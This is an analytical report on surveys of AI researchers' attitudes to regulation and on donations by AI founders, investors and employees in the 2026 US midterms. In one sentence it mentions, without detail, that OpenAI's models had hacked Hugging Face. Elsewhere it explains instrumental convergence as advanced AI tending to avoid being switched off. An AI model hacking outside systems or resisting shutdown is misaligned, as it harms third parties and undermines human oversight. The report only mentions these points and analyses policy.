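The best evidence on regulation comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, conducted between August and October 2024. Pew found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 conferences. Some of the conferences dealt with business, policy or ethics, so "AI experts" includes more than technical researchers.

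In the chapter *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), 56% of these experts were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Another 21% were unsure, which leaves less than a quarter who mainly feared too much regulation. About six in ten members of the public also feared too little regulation. This agreement is surprising because only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 51% of the public.

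Public opinion has not changed since. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026, in which 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. Even among Republicans, 53% chose "too little". The results vary with the wording of the question, though. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports a smaller gap on future federal rules, with 41% of Americans expecting them not to go far enough and 27% expecting them to go too far.

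In the Pew survey, 53% of the experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Many of the experts evidently wanted more regulation even though they doubted the government would do it well. Distrust of the state therefore does not by itself lead people to oppose regulation, though investors sometimes cite the incompetence of regulators as their reason for opposing a bill.

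An earlier survey shows that researchers also see what regulation costs. Bao (2022), in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,352 US-based authors of AI papers in March and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The response rate was 8%. Respondents rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral:

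| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Regulating AI may significantly slow down important scientific progress | 3.22 |
| Existing regulations for AI research are sufficient | 2.71 |
| Advancing AI quickly matters more than protecting society from its unknown risks | 2.29 |
| Existing regulations for AI applications are sufficient | 2.24 |

On average, the researchers accepted the industry's main argument against regulation but still thought there was too little of it. They were also noticeably more supportive of new rules for applications than for research, their own work, much as founders are more supportive of regulation that applies to others.

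Researchers' support for regulation weakens when the danger seems remote. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 researchers and 825 members of the American public in May 2024 about AI systems that might one day have feelings. Two-thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, but researchers split almost evenly, 41% to 40%. The typical researcher saw only a 1% chance that any existed yet. Still, 78% of researchers rejected the idea that governments should never regulate these systems.

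### Regulating the model or its use

Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz want laws to regulate how people use AI and to leave its development alone. Researchers agree with the first part. Nearly a quarter of the worries that O'Donovan and colleagues collected concerned what people do with AI, including malicious use, misuse and blind trust in its answers. But two-thirds of the researchers also thought that the creators of AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects.

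The specialists in the Delphi study put still more weight on developers. For nearly all of the study's 24 risks, they assigned a high share of the responsibility to the companies that build general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and much less to users. One reason is that a safeguard in the model can reduce many dangers at once, while a business that buys the model may notice a problem too late to prevent it.

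These findings don't show that AI researchers would support a bill like SB 1047. "Responsible" might mean legally liable, or only that developers should take care. Most of the researchers in the London survey also wanted advanced models to be open-source, and one of the investors' better objections to SB 1047 was that it threatened open models. A researcher who wants developers to be responsible and models to be open could be unsure whether to support the bill.

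### Universities, companies and frontier laboratories

Researchers at universities and those at companies differ most clearly in how much they trust companies. In the Pew survey, 60% of the university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those who worked for companies. The two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI.

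Company researchers in the London survey were also more likely than academics to think that the public worries too much about AI. Other differences were small. For example, 47% of academics wanted AI companies to get explicit permission from creators before training on their work, as did 43% of company researchers, even though their own employers would have to get that permission.

"Industry" includes both a bank's machine-learning team and the laboratories that build frontier models, and researchers at those laboratories may be more alarmed than academics. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven then working at frontier companies and four who had left them. They asked about AI that automates AI research and so helps build its successors.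 Twenty researchers named this automation among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the laboratory researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

The interviewees disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. Nearly all favoured some form of transparency. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, is mostly a transparency law.

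Seventeen of the interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities to themselves. The one startup founder in the group disagreed, saying that "holding a model back is expensive" because laboratories need to show investors that revenue is growing. This founder saw the same risk in terms of a business constraint, but one person's answer doesn't show what founders in general think.

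Twenty-five people are also too few to establish much about laboratories and universities. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and recruited partly from people who had published on self-improving AI, who presumably find the idea more plausible than most other researchers do. Still, the employees who signed the July 2026 open letter on pacing AI had the same concern.

### Researchers beside founders

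The table compares the 2017 survey of founders with the surveys of researchers. "Not asked" means that none of these surveys included a comparable question for that group. Investors have no column because every entry would be "Not asked".

| Question | Founders | AI researchers | Who asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulation** | | | |
| Does regulation of business do more harm than good? | 2.61 on a four-point scale of agreement | Not asked | Broockman and colleagues |
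| Should there be more or fewer rules for drones, self-driving cars and internet data? | Leaned towards more | Not asked | Broockman and colleagues |
| Will US regulation of AI go too far or not far enough? | Not asked | 56% not far enough | McClain and colleagues |
| Are existing rules for AI applications sufficient? | Not asked | 2.24 on a five-point scale of agreement | Bao |
| Are red lines for AI a good idea? | Not asked | Split (25 interviews) | Field and colleagues |
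| **Trust in institutions** | | | |
| Does the government run social programmes for the poor well? | Slightly more said no than yes | Not asked | Broockman and colleagues |
| Can the government regulate AI effectively? | Not asked | 53% had little or no confidence | McClain and colleagues |
| Will companies develop and use AI responsibly? | Not asked | 55% had little or no confidence | McClain and colleagues |
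| **Catastrophic risk** | | | |
| How likely is a catastrophic outcome from AI? | Not asked | Roughly 40% said more than 10% | AI Impacts |
| What one thing most worries you about AI? | Not asked | 3.4% named existential risk | O’Donovan and colleagues |

No row in the table has answers from both groups. The second and third rows come closest to a comparison, and they suggest the two groups may disagree less than the fight over SB 1047 implied. In 2017, founders leaned towards more rules for new technology, as researchers later did for AI. Researchers differ more sharply from the venture firms that lobbied against AI laws, but those firms represented only their own positions.

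In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers. According to Bao's summary of the results, the researchers trusted scientific associations and international institutions more than the public did, and trusted the military less. The survey predates ChatGPT, the first frontier safety laws and most of the money now in the field, so it is poor evidence of what researchers think today.

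### What could explain a difference?

If a survey did find researchers much more willing than founders to accept frontier safety rules, there would be at least four possible explanations. Existing surveys only partly support each one.

Founders and researchers may differ because people who start companies liked markets more from the beginning. But many AI researchers studied computer science, and Stanford's computer science students in 2018 shared the founders' support for redistribution without tight regulation. Researchers' politics also look a little like the founders'. In Bao's survey, researchers placed themselves at 2.2 on social issues and 2.6 on economic ones, on a scale from 1 (liberal) to 5 (conservative). However, nobody seems to have asked them about florists, unions or taxes, so it is unclear whether they share the founders' unusual combination of views.

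Bao's survey allows a rough test of whether political values shape researchers' views of AI. More conservative researchers saw less risk and more benefit, but the links were weak. Economic and social ideology, together with two measures of faith in science and scientists, explained only about 5% of the variation in how risky researchers thought AI was. The list of risks covered inequality, concentrated power, lost liberties and lost jobs, but not extinction, for which ideology might matter more or less.

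Company researchers' financial stake could explain their greater trust in companies and their view that the public worries too much, since many of them own shares in their employers. However, people who distrust AI companies are unlikely to take jobs at them, and employees may know about safety measures that outsiders don't. A financial stake also doesn't explain why researchers at frontier laboratories took explosive growth more seriously than academics did, unless they were promoting their employers' technology.

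Researchers' technical knowledge may let them see dangers that a founder who merely buys access to a model would miss. A survey by Field, who emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies, offers some support. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The respondents least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned.

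People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety, so the link between familiarity with safety ideas and concern doesn't show that learning about safety makes people worry. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers in his sample from a single fellowship programme. They were both very familiar with the ideas and very concerned, so a handful of people may account for much of the link. Asked to rate from 1 to 5 whether catastrophic risks were overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry researchers 3.57. The last two groups, which both have plenty of technical knowledge, leaned slightly towards "overstated".

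Nationality could make the researchers surveyed look friendlier to regulation than the founders, even if occupation had no effect. The founders in the 2017 survey were American citizens or residents, while three-quarters of the researchers in the London survey worked outside the United States. According to Stanford HAI, only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54% and a high of 81% in Singapore. Nationality cannot explain the results from Pew or Bao, because all their respondents lived or worked in the United States.

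Of the four explanations, financial stake is the best supported for the difference in views of companies, but all four have little support for the difference in views of regulation. The simplest way to tell the explanations apart would be to survey American researchers and founders in the same month and ask who owns shares in AI companies. Without such a survey, seven years of change in AI could account for the whole difference.

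### Hinton and Bengio against LeCun and Li

News coverage often presents the disagreement among researchers as a contest between a few famous people. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio think that AI could endanger human civilisation, and both signed a letter supporting SB 1047. Field reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for work on neural networks, considers the chance of an existential catastrophe to be effectively zero. All three helped to invent the technology, so a lack of understanding can hardly explain their disagreement.

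Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li differ more in their circumstances than in their expertise. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Bengio is a professor in Montreal. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist during the dispute over SB 1047, which Meta opposed. Li, a Stanford professor who also opposed the bill, was starting a company called World Labs with money from Andreessen Horowitz. This pattern fits the view that financial interests explain policy positions, but these four are known partly because they disagree, and anyone could pick four others who fit it badly. Dario Amodei, for example, is a former researcher with an enormous stake in AI who wants the government to be able to block his own company's models.

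Li's position also differs somewhat from LeCun's. In her published objection to SB 1047, she argued that the bill would harm universities, small companies and open-source developers, rather than disputing whether AI is dangerous. After the veto, she helped lead the expert group whose report became the basis for SB 53.

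## How have founders and investors used money and access to shape AI rules?

A $25 million donation is better evidence that somebody cares about an outcome than a survey answer, which is free to give. Before the 2026 midterm elections, founders, investors and employees of AI companies gave millions to groups on both sides of AI regulation. The group that wanted light regulation started with far more money, but by November some of its donors had left, and it had lost the competitive general election race on which it spent the most. Opponents of regulation had more success in May, when three technology billionaires telephoned President Trump.

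### What a donation can reveal

A donation doesn't show why the donor gave it. Someone who donates to a candidate who is certain to win is probably buying goodwill, and may not share the candidate's views on AI. If a group has several aims, its funders may dislike some of them.

The size of a gift is also a poor measure of how strongly the donor feels, because $200,000 may be a bigger sacrifice for an employee than $25 million is for a founder. Donations provide no evidence about the views of people who gave nothing, which includes nearly all founders. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) describes the donors as "an incredibly small group of corporations, executives, and investors".

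### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it had $100 million for AI-friendly candidates in both parties and shared David Sacks's views on regulation. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, investor Ron Conway and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm gave a combined $50 million, according to *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026). Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million.

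The group copied the method of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who favour regulation, and rewarding possible allies in both parties. If this works, it works mostly by making legislators drop bills for fear of being targeted next.

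Leading the Future says it opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Hardly anyone favours undue constraints, so its aims are clearer from the candidates it supported. Rozen found that one of them, Andy Barr of Kentucky, wanted Congress to block state AI laws, and that two others opposed "heavy-handed" regulation.

The donation matches what Andreessen and Horowitz have written about AI for years. Brockman's position is less clear. In 2025 he wrote that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation", and in September 2026 he signed the voluntary White House Accord for OpenAI. He also said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions.

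### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The group spent more than $8.1 million against him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District to Micah Lasher.

More AI money supported Bores than opposed him, so the result was not a clear victory for money over regulation. Public First, a rival network with backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million to support him. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, as Hashim and Irwin (2026) noted in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Because both candidates wanted AI rules, the result gives little evidence of whether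 the district's voters wanted them too.

Leading the Future may have cared less about who won the seat than about warning other legislators. There is little sign that the warning worked in Congress. A month after the primary, a Republican and a Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits but would also override state laws, as Leading the Future wants. Bores thought the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

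### Public First and the Guardrails Alliance

Public First launched a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. It has the same structure, with one super PAC for each party and an affiliated nonprofit called Public First Action. Anthropic had given the nonprofit at least $40 million by October, Rozen reported. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

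Sledge reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit Public First Action millions of dollars on condition that it not spend the money on elections. The condition has a limited effect, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for lobbying and other donors' money for campaigns. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to the network's Democratic super PAC, which spent heavily on Bores.

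Anthropic's donations are consistent with its public support for safety rules, but they don't settle whether it acts from conviction or commercial interest.

The Guardrails Alliance was a smaller opponent of Leading the Future. Two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, started it in June 2026 with about $5 million from technology workers, labour unions and parents (Constantin, *Guardrails Alliance*, 2026). It hoped to raise $15 million, and by mid-October it had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported.

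### Why the totals differ

Published totals for AI money in the midterms range from $28 million to $250 million. They differ mostly in whether they count money promised, given or spent, and in which groups they include.

| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Leading the Future's announced funds, August 2025 | Fortune |
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to the industry's super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, by September 2026 | Campaign Legal Center |
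| $28.4 million | Spending by Leading the Future and its affiliates, by mid-October | Hashim and Irwin |
| $50.7 million | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First in primaries | Sledge |
| $79 million | Spending by all AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |

The Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic among the donors of the $180 million, so not all of the money was given to oppose regulation. The groups also did not spend everything they received. Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million in the bank, and it may never have received some of the $100 million it announced.

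The largest total, $250 million, includes cryptocurrency. It comes from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, and about $170 million of it was cryptocurrency money. That leaves roughly $80 million for AI, which agrees with the $79 million in the table. (Stan took that figure from White's own tracker.)

Leading the Future probably spent more in total than the $28.4 million Hashim and Irwin counted, which may include only what the network reported spending for or against particular candidates. The network paid more than $30 million to newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. In May the Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that such payments hide which advertisers and consultants did the work. Leading the Future says its methods are legal,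 and the commission did not have enough members to rule on the complaint.

### Three calls to the White House

After Anthropic developed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding ways to hack software, officials spent weeks negotiating an executive order on voluntary testing. Trump dropped the order in May 2026. Many people in Washington had thought it was certain to go ahead, Kahn reported.

David Sacks left his White House job in March but still attended official briefings on the order in the week of its planned signing, and reportedly said he would not oppose it. On 21 May, the day it was due to be signed, he called Trump to object. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls, and there were reportedly also attempts to get Vice President JD Vance's staff to raise concerns. Trump postponed the signing indefinitely, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did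 not want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China.

The callers evidently had more influence that day than Trump's voters. More than 60 prominent Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had just asked him in an open letter to have the government test and approve powerful models. The next day, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted government testing before release.

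The calls may not have decided the matter. Officials were already arguing over whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should run the tests. A week earlier, Trump's chief of staff had publicly rebuked an adviser who compared the plan to drug approval. The callers may have persuaded a president who already had doubts.

Donations alone do not explain who got their way. Musk had spent heavily to help elect Trump and other Republicans in 2024. But the Brockmans gave about $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, and Trump dropped the order that OpenAI favoured. Sacks's influence seems to have come at least as much from his time as Trump's adviser as from money.

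The success was also fairly brief. In September, Trump signed the Accord, in which Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies agreed to outside evaluation. But that agreement was voluntary too, so the callers still avoided a legal requirement.

### Brockman and Conway pull back

Leading the Future had announced that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February it told The New York Times that it expected the second half by the end of March. The money did not come, and on 30 September the newspaper reported that the Brockmans would not give it.

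In June, OpenAI president Greg Brockman told staff in a Slack message that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" to the AI super PAC he had supported. He wrote that he felt "terrible" that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here", and that he was thinking about "how to turn the ship" (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*).

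According to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, the message came ten days after OpenAI published a blog post distancing itself from the group, which puts it in mid-June. The Bores primary had not yet happened, and OpenAI had not yet disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, so neither a lost election nor the hack can explain why Brockman stopped giving. Pressure from employees, some of whom saw the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation, is a much better explanation. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, also credits the staff, based on internal Slack messages.

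OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had never donated to a super PAC and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". But Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, had advised on setting up the super PAC Leading the Future, as an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed in Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Lehane later said that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics", objecting to how the group campaigned rather than to its goals.

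Conway's reversal is less well documented. In October, Jay Carney, who works for him, said that Conway regretted giving money to Leading the Future. Conway is a major Democratic donor, and Hashim and Irwin think the group alienated supporters from both parties by making partisan moves. If that was his reason, he may regret helping Republicans but still hold the same views on AI rules.

Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September. By then, about 100 Democratic campaign staff had signed a letter asking their party's leaders to refuse its help.

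### The November results

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and AI super PACs "struggled to turn spending into victories", according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Leading the Future's most expensive competitive race in the general election was for the Senate in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million to support the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

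Another candidate backed by AI money lost in North Carolina. Leading the Future had spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win a Republican primary there, and the Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her in the general election. In Colorado, Public First helped the Democrat Manny Rutinel defeat a Republican incumbent. A super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, the cryptocurrency founder who had backed Kamala Harris in 2024, had also spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in the primary.

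But these results are weak evidence that voters punished candidates for accepting help from opponents of regulation. Most Republicans backed by either AI network in close races lost, including those backed by Public First. In Alabama, Public First had spent $960,000 on a Republican who won his primary and then lost to the Democratic incumbent. It was a strong year for Democrats, and many of these Republicans would probably have lost even without AI money.

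Votes on data centres are easier to interpret because no party or candidate was on the ballot. Stan reported that voters rejected the centres in 40 of 41 local measures. But people can oppose a data centre because of its noise and electricity use without having an opinion on safety tests for frontier models.

A super PAC can also make its record look good by supporting candidates who are almost certain to win. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Leading the Future also spent most of its roughly $10 million for the general election on safe seats. That money probably changed no results, but the winners may be more willing to take the group's calls.

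This kind of spending is weak evidence of a donor's opinions on AI. For example, Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a candidate who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

### Founders, investors and employees

| Donor | Role | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm | Investors | Leading the Future | $50 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Founder and his wife | Leading the Future | $25 million |
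| Anthropic | AI company | Public First Action | At least $40 million |
| Dario Amodei | Founder | Public First | $1 million |
| Staff of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Employees | Public First | Over $2 million |
| Two OpenAI workers | Employees | Guardrails Alliance | $205,000 |

Founders gave to both sides of the AI regulation debate. Brockman and Amodei both co-founded frontier AI companies and run them in similar circumstances, so neither their occupation nor a disposition common to founders can explain why they funded opposing sides. The largest known gifts from investors went to Leading the Future, but they came from one firm and a few individuals, so they don't establish what most venture capitalists think.

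The clearest division was inside OpenAI. Pho and Waldron's *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (2026) found that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups that backed him, while Brockman was funding the campaign against him. One member of the technical staff gave $200,000 to a group called Dream NYC. Anthropic employees gave to the same side as their chief executive.

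The OpenAI donations are more informative than the Anthropic ones. Anthropic employees who give to Public First are supporting their company's policy and perhaps the value of its shares, whereas OpenAI employees who give to the Guardrails Alliance are opposing their company's president with no obvious financial gain. But a few people gave most of the money, and employees who felt strongly enough to donate may not be typical. The OpenAI employees' success in changing Brockman's plans is better evidence of widespread discontent, because two or three unhappy donors would not have been much of a distraction.

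### New policies or new tactics?

OpenAI changed its policy before the elections, so losing races cannot have caused the change. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress on 9 September for mandatory safety requirements based on what a model can do. In *Behind the Curtain*, he told VandeHei and Allen (2026) that his team was acting urgently because of "rapidly advancing capabilities". The team had been preparing proposals since August and planned to release them just after the elections.

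Expecting to lose may still have mattered. OpenAI timed its campaign for a Congress it expected to be harsher, and Lehane called election day an "electoral portal from one era to the next". In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. This was a judgement on the method, which someone could hold whether they wanted strict rules or none.

Leading the Future changed its language and its choice of races more than its aims. In October its spokesperson said it wanted a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework", but an affiliated nonprofit was still running ads for a national standard to replace state rules. Andreessen and Horowitz have given no public sign that they regret their donations. Hashim expects the group to return in 2028 with a more partisan plan.

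OpenAI changed its methods on data centres but kept the same goal. It planned to offer local people a say in new projects and a share of the benefits, and to call the buildings "AI compute campuses". According to Yildirim, it is also one of the backers of a new group that will work with local politicians from 2027 to prevent bans on building data centres.
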